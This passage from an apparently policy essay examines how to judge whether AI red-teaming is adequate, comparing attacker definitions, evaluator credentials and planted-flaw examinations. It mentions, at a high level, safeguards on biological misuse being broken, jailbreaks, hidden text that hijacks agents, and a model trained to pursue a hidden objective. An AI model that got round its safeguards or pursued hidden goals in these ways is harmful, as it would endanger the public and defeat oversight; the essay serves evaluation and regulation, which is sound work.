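Such a floor would catch real failures. The first of the UK institute's two systems had a publicly known weakness that an expert exploited in ten minutes. If the developer's evaluators never tried it, they fell below the floor, and a judge can find that without considering how clever attackers might be. Evaluators who missed the second system's flaw might well have cleared the floor, because exploiting it took more than seven hours and a new attack. Whether their evaluation was adequate would then depend on the rest of the developer's evidence, such as proof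 that monitoring would catch an attack in progress.

The main practical danger is that developers will do only enough testing to meet the minimum standard. Further testing costs money, and the public already tends to mistake red-teaming for certification. A regulator could refuse to call an evaluation that meets the minimum a pass, but a company might still call it one in its marketing.

The rule that ordinary skill can never show adequacy is also too strict for small risks. Suppose only 50 people ever attack a local shop's chatbot, and the worst they could get is a discount code. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw that the testers missed, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of them will, and little would follow if they did. Ordinary testing is surely adequate there because the attackers are few and the possible loss is small, but somebody has to establish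 both of those facts separately. The floor is most defensible as the weaker claim that ordinary skill is always necessary but is sufficient only when the threat is modest. For a more dangerous system, the judge also has to know which attackers the system must withstand, and some existing rules specify them.

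## Rules that define the attacker instead of the tester

Computer security and data protection rules already use an imagined attacker to judge defences. They describe the skill, knowledge and means that an attacker is likely to have, and the defences are good enough if that attacker would fail. The AI equivalent is a notional attacker with a stated level of skill, time and budget, whom a system must withstand.

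### Attack potential

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives the most detailed description of the attacker. It is the handbook for an international standard that governments and companies use to certify the security of computer products. Evaluators score what an attack would require under five headings, and the total is its attack potential.

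| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; for two, three, four, five and six months, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 respectively; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
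| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware, and knows the techniques for inventing new attacks. An attack needs multiple experts only if its steps require expert skill in quite different fields, such as cryptography and chip tampering.

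Knowledge of the product ranges from what anyone can find online to details that only a few of the developer's staff know. The window of opportunity depends on how much access and how many copies of the product the attacker needs, and on the risk of getting caught. If there is no adequate window, the attack is impossible and gets no score. Standard equipment includes attack scripts that anyone can download, while a network of hundreds of linked computers counts as specialised.

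An attack that scores 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. One resource can make up for another. An attack that takes a layman six months, using only public information and standard equipment, scores 17. So does one that takes an expert a month and some sensitive information (6 + 4 + 7).

Before the evaluation, whoever writes the product's security claims chooses the level of attacker it should resist. Evaluators then list possible attacks, analyse them, and test them where analysis isn't enough. If an attack at or below the chosen level succeeds, the product fails. For example, a product claimed to resist High attackers fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds, though it may still resist Moderate attackers. An attack worth 25 points or more never counts against a product, even if it works, so Common Criteria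 openly excludes the most capable attackers.

### Guessing a pass number

A worked example in the handbook describes an attack on a system where users log in with a pass number of four to six digits. The system rejects numbers that repeat a digit and simple runs such as 3456. Evaluators assume the worst case, a four-digit number. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers without repeated digits. Excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026.

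The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes. A patient attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without ever locking the terminal. On average the attacker has to try half the numbers, so the attack takes

2,513 / 60 ≈ 42 hours.

The attack's forty-two hours fall between a day and a week, so they score 1. A layman could carry it out with standard equipment and no knowledge of the product, which adds nothing to the score. Common Criteria describes access to the terminals as "easy", gives the attack a total of 1, and rates it below Basic.

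This doesn't match the handbook's tables. They give easy access one point, which would make the total 2, and they rate every total from 0 to 9 as Basic. The verdict is the same either way, because an attack that scores this low makes the product fail at every level. But if the official example contains a scoring error, working evaluators will presumably make some too. The handbook also says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

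These rules would certainly need adjusting for AI. The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke two systems' safeguards against biological misuse, one in 10 minutes and the other in more than 7 hours. Suppose that both attacks needed only public information, standard equipment and an ordinary user's access. Neither would score anything for time, because both took less than a day. The quicker attack used a publicly known weakness, so a proficient person might have managed it, which would score 3 points. The slower one needed an expert, which would score 6. Both attacks would be rated Basic, and both systems would fail at every level, even though one took far longer to break.

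If the slower attack had required specially written programs, it would have scored 4 more points and reached Enhanced-Basic, so that system would have passed at the lowest level. A version for AI would need to distinguish minutes from hours and allow for scores that fall quickly. Common Criteria recognises that freely distributed tools let people with little expertise carry out attacks that others devised, and a jailbreak posted online does the same.

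### The motivated intruder

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a less numerical test. Data protection law stops applying to information once nobody can reasonably be expected to work out who it describes. An organisation that wants to publish anonymised records must therefore consider who might try to identify people in them. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* requires the organisation to ask whether a "motivated intruder" would be likely to succeed. This guidance is current, but the ICO has had it under review since the law changed in June 2025.

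The organisation should assume that the intruder is reasonably competent, can use resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and will investigate, for example by questioning people who know the person or advertising for information. The ICO's list of likely sources includes church records, the electoral roll, press archives, social media, other anonymised data and AI chatbots.

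This basic intruder has no specialist skill or equipment and doesn't commit crimes. But the ICO warns that an intruder may well use specialist skills and equipment and break the law if the data are valuable enough, so an organisation releasing financial data or confidential files should also consider more capable intruders. It must consider personal knowledge too, since someone might recognise a relative in a crime map when a stranger would not. However, the organisation needs a reasonable basis for assuming such knowledge, and a correct guess does not count as identification.

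Motivation plays a much larger part here than in attack potential. Common Criteria leaves it out of the points because it is hard to turn into a probability of attack. The ICO asks organisations to consider journalists, stalkers, estranged partners, industrial spies, and researchers who want to show that the anonymisation is weak. In one of its examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme's participants for three years but refuses in the fourth, because there are fewer participants, more information about them is public, and a high-profile event has given people a reason to identify them.

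The test's weakness is that the ICO sets no limit on how much time or money the intruder will spend, although organisations have to consider how much of each identification would take. "Reasonably competent" is also about as vague as "ordinary skill". In 2006 Netflix released film ratings it considered anonymous, from 500,000 subscribers, and researchers identified some of the subscribers by comparing the ratings with a public film website. It is debatable whether a reasonably competent person would have known how to make that comparison.

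### Misuse and theft in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for the riskiest AI models contains two descriptions of attackers, which are easy to confuse because only one includes numbers.

Appendix 3.2, on model evaluation, requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, and Samwald and colleagues add that companies must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. If the scenario is a criminal gang that uses a model to write malicious software, the evaluators must be able to get as much out of the model as the gang could. Their tools and software must also match those the model's users are likely to have. The appendix gives no figures for the gang's size, skill or budget, so the company chooses them when it writes the scenario and can make the test easier by assuming a weaker gang.

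The glossary defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by people roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target company. On the Common Criteria scale, an attack that took them three months would score at least 20 points, or High: 10 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment.

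This definition governs the developer's own security, not model evaluation. It belongs to Measure 6.1, which requires a company to state whom its security is meant to keep out, including these outsiders and hostile insiders. The main worry is model theft. Neither an evaluator nor a regulator can cite the glossary, whether to show that a red team of ten with a million euros meets Appendix 3.2 or to demand such a team.

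Appendix 3.2 has no figures of its own, but these would fit it poorly because they describe thieves breaking in. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon may need only an account and some patience, and might know far more biology than the thieves and far less about computer networks.

### The imagined novice

When it comes to biological weapons, AI developers often worry most about people with very modest skills, because a model that helps them could greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

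That wording describes the attacker's education but not their budget or how long they will persist, and it does not define "significantly". The developer can also revise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version that year. In May, Anthropic (2026) changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Such updates are sensible, but a patent owner cannot redefine the skilled person in this way, because a court decides the level of skill from evidence about the field.

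*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes its novice more fully, as someone acting alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The red team must have at least the novice's resources, access to the model and information about its safeguards, and its members must be better than novices on average. The hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company.

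With the attacker defined, the developer can turn the red team's results into an estimate of risk. Suppose a novice makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* a day, and getting past the safeguards for all of them takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then a novice who faces safeguards needs

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

days to reach the chance of success that an unguarded model would have given them after *r*/*Q* days. The developer multiplies the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long novices are willing to spend, by the number of attempts a year and the damage that each success would do.

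Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 novices make an attempt each year. Each must complete 150 requests, at five a day, and then has a 10 percent chance of success. Without safeguards, the requests take 30 days. If half the novices persist that long, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 a year. If the red team finds that the safeguards add 60 days, and only one novice in 20 would persist for 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year.

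The estimate depends heavily on the red team's skill and effort. If the team was bored or inept, and the safeguards would delay a real novice by only 10 days, the attempt takes 40 days. If 40 percent of novices would persist that long, the true figure is 0.8 successes a year, eight times the estimate. The novice, the requests and the safeguards are the same in both calculations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, of which the number of attempts is perhaps the hardest to know.

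### Real novices in a laboratory

Researchers can also recruit and observe real novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off.

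The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

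| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (*P* = 0.059) and was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7 against 62.5 percent). The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

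The models were less useful than you would expect from their scores on biology tests. They often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the study, the AI users came to think less of the models' help, while the group without AI increasingly believed it would have helped them.

This is much better evidence about novices than a developer's intuition, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless when novices use it. So few people finished that the result for the core tasks is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The models are also well over a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

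The participants only roughly matched the imagined novice. Most were undergraduates, and about four-fifths studied science or technology, which is close to Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds". They had free use of a laboratory that a lone attacker with $30,000 might struggle to reproduce. But they had only 156 hours, and less reason to care about the result than someone intent on mass murder.

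The trial also exposes an ambiguity in Appendix 3.2. Even after four hours of training, these novices were poor at eliciting the models' knowledge, so evaluators could easily match them. But the appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so matching the attacker's ability is only a minimum. The added requirement is wise because novices can learn, or copy a better user's prompts.

### Who plays the attacker

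Each way of defining the attacker leaves different work for the judge.

| Notional person | What the definition fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a stated attack potential | The total of time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment | Which level the product should resist |
| Motivated intruder | Motives, methods and likely sources | Time, budget and the meaning of "reasonably competent" |
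| Misuse actor in Appendix 3.2 | That evaluators must match their elicitation | Who they are and what they can do |
| Novice in the example safety case | Experience, budget and minimum persistence | How many try, and how good they are at jailbreaking |
| Notional red-teamer | How a competent tester would work | Which attackers to prepare for |

If the system must withstand a lone novice with $30,000, the judge knows roughly what money and tools the test called for, but not how skillfully the testers used them. As in any red-teaming, their skill matters little if an attack succeeds and its score is within the attacker's means, but it matters a great deal if every attack fails.

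A developer worried about laymen could hire testers with the same level of skill, and the laboratory trial did something similar. This is a good way to learn what a typical novice can do, but a poor way to show that no novice will succeed. Even if none of the trial's 77 AI users had completed the core tasks, a true success rate of about 4 percent would have remained plausible, and a released model may have thousands of such users. A skilled tester is more likely to find the trick that one of them would discover by luck. The tester may also find attacks that no layman would, which makes the system look worse than it is, but for dangerous systems that error is better than missing an attack a layman could find.

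The definitions also require a judgment about a skilled person. To score an attack at 3 points for expertise rather than 6, an evaluator has to decide what a proficient person could have done, which is very close to asking what would have been obvious to someone of ordinary skill. Two evaluators who disagree about what proficient people can do will give the same attack different scores.

The organisations that define attackers also address the competence of testers. Common Criteria tells evaluators to "assume the role" of the attacker, but even those who play the weakest one are expected to know the flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. For Enhanced-Basic attackers and above, they must also search conference papers and university theses. Common Criteria leaves checking evaluators' competence to the national bodies that run certification. CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity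 evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard for evaluations with a time limit, defines skill levels for evaluators and a method for calculating attack potential. The ICO lets an organisation play the intruder itself, but suggests that it consider hiring experts in intruder testing or ethical hacking, who may know of sources and techniques that its own staff have overlooked. The EU code requires evaluators to match the relevant misuse actors and lists the qualifications that evaluators should have.

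## Whether credentials can stand for competence

Courts in patent cases usually describe ordinary skill as a degree plus some years of work, and often let more of one make up for less of the other. The pedal designer in *KSR*, for example, had an undergraduate degree or equivalent experience. A regulator could describe the notional red-teamer the same way, perhaps as someone with a computer science degree and three years of experience attacking AI models, and require real evaluators to match the description.

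### A degree plus years of work

The formula is convenient because the two sides in a lawsuit can often agree on it before trial, and a judge who knows no engineering can check whether a witness meets it. Writing down "undergraduate degree" also makes it harder for the judge to gradually raise the standard to that of the best designer in the industry.

A degree is weak evidence of what its holder would try. In *KSR*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned from the pedals already on the market, the known problem of chafing wires and the spread of computer-controlled throttles. It would probably have reached the same result for a designer with a master's degree.

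In patent law, the formula describes an imaginary person, so nobody needs the degree to get a patent. A rule about evaluators, by contrast, determines which real people may do the work. If the rule is wrong, companies will turn away able testers and accept poor ones every time they apply it.

A credential is still some evidence of skill. In the earlier example, a system has a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw, which a good tester would find 90 percent of the time and a poor one 20 percent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 percent of testers with a doctorate are good, and 20 percent of those without one. A tester known only to have a doctorate then has a 62 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and a clean report from that tester leaves a 14 percent chance that the system has the flaw. A clean report from a tester without a doctorate leaves a 22 percent chance. If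 the judge knew that the tester was good, a clean report would leave a 4 percent chance.

### Qualifications in the EU code

In Appendix 3.4 of the EU code, Samwald and colleagues use a loose version of the formula for the teams that evaluate the riskiest models. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists "indicative qualifications", any of which can show one or the other:

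- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from a field with transferable knowledge.

These credentials are evidence of quite different abilities. A virologist with a PhD can recognise a dangerous answer but may never have got a model to give one. Designing a widely used benchmark is closer to red-teaming, but people who write good benchmarks are not always good at inventing attacks. Nothing on the list requires anyone on the team to have broken a safeguard.

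The appendix sets stricter requirements for resources. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team must also get relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions and earlier test results. It needs enough computing power to repeat long tests, and enough engineering support to catch software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

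The team also needs time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a strict minimum, but a developer that allowed only two days would need to explain why.

Appendix 3.5 also requires companies to use independent outside evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". They also need security procedures and, if they see confidential information, must agree to protect it. These requirements are stricter in one respect than those for evaluation teams, because they include experience of evaluating models. However, the appendix does not require a degree or specify how much experience is enough, in years or otherwise.

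A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, under the code's definition, as a model that already counts as a safe reference. It can also do without them if it cannot find anyone adequately qualified, even though it started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

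The code does not quantify that uncertainty, but it could be large. Suppose the company's own team has an even chance of finding the flaw in the earlier example. If the team finds nothing, an 18 percent chance of a flaw remains. If an outsider with the same chance of finding it had also searched independently and found nothing, that figure would have fallen to about 10 percent.

The exception also means that requiring higher credentials can lead to less testing. The company initially decides who is adequately qualified. If it sets a standard that nobody meets, it may release the model without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could challenge that decision, but it would need its own view of what adequate qualification means.

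### The AI Office's scoring system

The European Commission's AI Office wants to develop at least part of a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. Evaluators should know the risk and have the skills to test for it, and the company whose model they test should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Participants liked the proposal overall but wanted parts of the scoring clarified. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

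Scoring has an advantage over a fixed requirement because strong practical work could make up for a missing degree. But a total can hide a serious weakness. A virus expert who knows nothing about AI models might get the same total as an evaluator who is fairly good at both. A minimum score for each skill would prevent this.

The European Commission invited applications to the workshop from people who could demonstrate high-quality evaluations, including red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps its users, or influential work on AI governance. It did not ask for a degree. Choosing people by their record seems reasonable for a discussion, but someone with a record of good policy papers may not be able to test a model.

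The proposed scores are for evaluators that companies hire. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model on its own behalf, it follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted five days after the workshop. The AI Act already requires these experts to have scientific or technical expertise in AI and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The regulation does not add a requirement for a degree or a set length of experience. The Commission normally sets the selection criteria in a call for expressions of interest. It may keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without another competition, appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure.

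The regulation is much more specific about independence and confidentiality. For example, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators' access may extend to everything the provider's employees can see, and the Commission may require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

A company that doubts an expert's competence can submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may end the appointment if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This high bar is presumably meant to stop companies from using objections to delay an evaluation. It also makes the original choice of expert more important.

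Leaving the criteria to each call makes some sense because testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks requires different people from testing whether it helps with biological weapons. But it also means that a judge will not find a general description of a competent evaluator in the regulation.

### Testers who attack banks

EU law is far more exact about people who test banks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), certain financial firms must let testers attack their live systems in secret, using intelligence about the criminals likely to target them. An external red team must meet these requirements:

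- a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems) and red-teaming;
- at least two more testers, each with at least two years' experience of the same work;
- participation in at least five previous assignments between them;
- at least five references from previous assignments, as well as detailed CVs, suitable certifications and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

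The smallest team the regulation permits has three people with nine years' experience between them. The team must also have a broad range of skills, including writing software that exploits weaknesses, getting into buildings and deceiving staff. The regulation does not require a degree. The required experience is better evidence of competence than a doctorate would be, because it is in the job the testers are about to do.

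Even these rules allow a firm, in exceptional circumstances, to hire testers who don't meet the requirements, if it takes measures to reduce the resulting risk and records them. The ESAs, the EU's financial supervisory authorities, drafted the rules. After a consultation, they revised the experience criteria to make them more flexible.

The regulation requires oversight as well as credentials. A public authority sees evidence of the testers' qualifications before the firm signs a contract, and can block the choice. The authority must also approve the attack plan, which covers at least three scenarios. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, with progress reports at least weekly. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can still test the later stages of an attack. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders replay what happened.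 The authority would have many chances to notice if a team with perfect credentials was doing poor work.

Twelve weeks is about 60 working days, three times the 20 days in the EU code's example for AI models. The difference in effort is even larger, because the 20 days include designing the tests and analysing the results, while the 12 weeks cover only the attack.

Copying the years of experience into rules for AI would be a mistake. A manager with five years' red-teaming experience in December 2026 would have started in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly anyone could have spent all that time attacking public chatbots. Most managers who met the requirement would have come from computer security, where *From Firewalls to Frontiers* found no red teams exploiting AI components. A shorter period combined with a number of completed AI assignments would make more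 sense.

### The White House accord

The American commitments are at the other extreme. Under the accord of 29 September 2026, six companies have promised the White House that they will bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord had no deadlines at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the companies and the administration agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

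None of these commitments sets a qualification for the auditor. They are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditor to finish. Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord never defines who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors. The complaint is still fair, because nothing in the December commitments settles these questions.

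Desai's remedy deserves more caution. It calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and commercial ties, and independent review of their work. Disclosure and review would help with any kind of assessor. Minimum qualifications are harder to set because, as Desai acknowledges, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors understand controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. An experienced auditor might expertly check that a company followed its test plan but not notice that the plan omitted an obvious attack.

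The industry may write the qualifications itself. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If its standards covered auditors, the companies would help decide who was competent to audit them.

| Who does the testing | Required background | Time for testing |
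|---|---|---|
| Evaluation teams under the EU code | Indicative: a PhD or equivalent, a published method, or three years' relevant work | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| Outside evaluators under the EU code | Expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models | The same |
| Experts the Commission appoints | Expertise in AI, with further criteria in each call | No general figure |
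| External testers of banks | Five years for the manager, two for each of two others, five past assignments | At least 12 weeks |
| Auditors under the White House accord | None in the December commitments | No date for finishing |

### The case against credentials

The most detailed objection to credential requirements comes from a company that would have to comply with them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* was submitted to the German economics ministry in April 2025, while the EU code was still a draft. It has no named author, but an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists it as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary.

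Microsoft argued that qualifications such as a PhD reflect one kind of assessor and are not based on any standard for measuring whether assessors are ready. It added that in large companies, researchers may design an evaluation while security or other engineers run it, so a single profile does not fit the whole team. It wanted the criteria to remain optional until there were verifiable standards.

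Microsoft had an obvious interest in lighter rules. It also asked for outside assessment to be optional, which was unlikely to bring in more varied assessors. But its point about evidence is a good one, because nobody seems to have shown that testers with doctorates find more flaws in AI models than testers without them. The final code still mentions a PhD, but only as one of several indicative qualifications, which answers much of the objection.

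The harm from a strict rule depends on how many good testers lack the credential. Suppose 1,000 people want to evaluate models, of whom 100 have a doctorate. With the invented rates used earlier, 60 of those 100 are good testers, as are 180 of the other 900. Requiring a doctorate raises the share of good testers among the candidates from 24 to 60 percent, but it excludes three-quarters of the good testers. That may be acceptable if only ten evaluators are needed, but it is a heavy loss in a field that already has too few evaluators.

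Software companies have long used outsiders without asking about their education. Many pay a "bug bounty" to anyone who reports a genuine security flaw. In its account of an October 2024 workshop, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy noted that software security had bounties, reporting systems and legal protections for these outsiders, while general-purpose AI did not yet have these. Speakers called for better legal and technical protection for outside evaluators.

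A bounty works without credentials because other people can reproduce the flaw. When a tester reports no flaws, there is nothing to reproduce, so the tester's skill matters, and a credential is at least some evidence of it. Credentials can also help developers decide whom to trust with dangerous material. The winner of an anonymous jailbreaking contest may be an excellent tester, but a developer would want to know more about that person before handing over a model with its biological safeguards removed.

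The most basic weakness of credentials is that they describe the testers rather than the test. The retailer's team in the earlier example tested only three languages, and its coverage would have been just as narrow if the team had held three doctorates. A judge who accepted those doctorates as proof of adequate testing would have missed the gap, which was obvious from the log. Credentials are therefore more useful for hiring testers than for judging their work.

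### Proving skill on planted flaws

Evaluators could instead show their skill on systems with planted flaws. An examiner would train several models to misbehave in particular ways, such as revealing private data after an unusual request, and give them to the evaluators without saying what is wrong. The examiner knows the answers, so anyone can count how many flaws the evaluators find.

A short examination can screen out poor testers. Suppose it has five planted flaws of equal difficulty, and the pass mark is four. A good tester, who has a 90 percent chance of finding each flaw independently, passes 92 percent of the time. A poor one, with a 20 percent chance, passes less than 1 percent of the time. If a fifth of the candidates are good and the rest are poor, about 97 percent of those who pass will be good, compared with 60 percent of the doctorate holders in the earlier example.

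Separating good testers from mediocre ones takes a longer examination. A tester who finds 60 percent of flaws would pass the five-flaw examination about a third of the time. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 16, that tester would pass about 5 percent of the time, while the good tester would pass 96 percent. Building 20 convincing flaws is much more work, and the examiner would need new ones regularly because candidates would talk to one another.

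Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth could only query the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, so its failure doesn't show that it was less skilled. An examination meant to measure skill must give every candidate the same access. It should also include some models with no planted flaw, to identify evaluators who report a problem in every model.

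A harder problem is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones, because examiners can plant only the kinds of flaws that somebody has already thought of. Suppose a tester finds 90 percent of planted flaws but only 40 percent of real ones. If that tester reports no flaws in a system that had a 30 percent chance of having one before the test, the remaining risk is about 20 percent, not the 4 percent that the examination result would suggest. Examiners could reduce this gap by recreating flaws that caused real incidents, as long as candidates had not already read about them.

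Planted flaws can also measure how thorough a particular evaluation is. Before testing, someone other than the testers adds ten flaws to the version to be tested. If the testers find eight of these and four genuine flaws, a rough estimate is that they also found 80 percent of the genuine flaws. That would mean there were about five, with one still missing. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, on ordinary programs.

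Planting flaws to test the testers is trickier with AI models, because training a flaw into a model may change its behaviour elsewhere, and the testers would then be examining a slightly different model from the one the public will use. The developer could also plant flaws that are easy to find, so a regulator or another outsider should choose them. A high score would still be only modest evidence that the testers had found the genuine flaws, but a low score would be more informative. If the testers missed eight of ten flaws that a competent tester should have found, their clean report would deserve little trust, whatever their qualifications.

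## What the notional red-teamer knows, and on what date

Whether a competent tester should have found a flaw depends on what she could have known when she tested. Patent law handles this by giving the skilled person a fixed body of knowledge and a fixed date. Both are harder to set for the notional red-teamer, because new attacks appear constantly and the people who discover the most dangerous ones often keep them secret.

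### What practitioners know

AI red-teaming is too young to have standard textbooks, but its common general knowledge now has better sources than scattered papers. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security weaknesses in software, publishes one for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model reads, first. NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning the same year, and MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. Testers also share free tools, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak, that automatically send known attacks to a model.

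The evidence from the research literature is weaker. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) identify five benchmarks that red-teamers use, including HarmBench and JailBench. But the studies they collected rarely mention any of the five, and mention general image collections far more often. Practitioners seem to agree on the main kinds of attack but not on a standard set of tests.

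Knowledge of attacks also goes out of date more slowly than the stream of new jailbreaks suggests. In ordinary software, a small change to the code often fixes a flaw, and the old attack stops working. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade studying adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them, and have made little progress on a defence. An attack a tester learned years ago may therefore still be worth trying.

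*From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends treating each weakness of this sort as a class, and each working attack within it as a separate vulnerability. Software security already does this, with one public catalogue for kinds of weakness and another for individual flaws in products. In patent law's terms, the class is common general knowledge, while the individual attack is usually only prior art. A competent tester knows that hidden text on a web page can hijack an agent, but has to look up the wording of a recent attack that worked.

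This shared knowledge is enough for a judge to say which kinds of attack the notional red-teamer would have tried, but not how she would have organised the work or whom she would have told about the results, since *From Firewalls to Frontiers* finds that AI red-teaming still lacks formal procedures and settled practices for disclosing flaws.

### Findings that stay secret

The skilled person's knowledge comes from what people have made public. USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) restates the American rule that a publication counts only if interested people of ordinary skill could find it with reasonable diligence. A report locked in a company's cabinet fails that test. This is fair to inventors, because the public can't learn from a discovery that someone has hidden.

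AI developers and governments have a good reason to hide some discoveries, since a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model is useful to anyone who reads it. Software researchers can often wait for a fix and then publish. When no fix exists, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests longer delays before disclosure and coordination among more parties. This is sensible, but it keeps the most dangerous knowledge secret the longest, so a standard based only on public knowledge would be weakest for the risks that could do the most harm.

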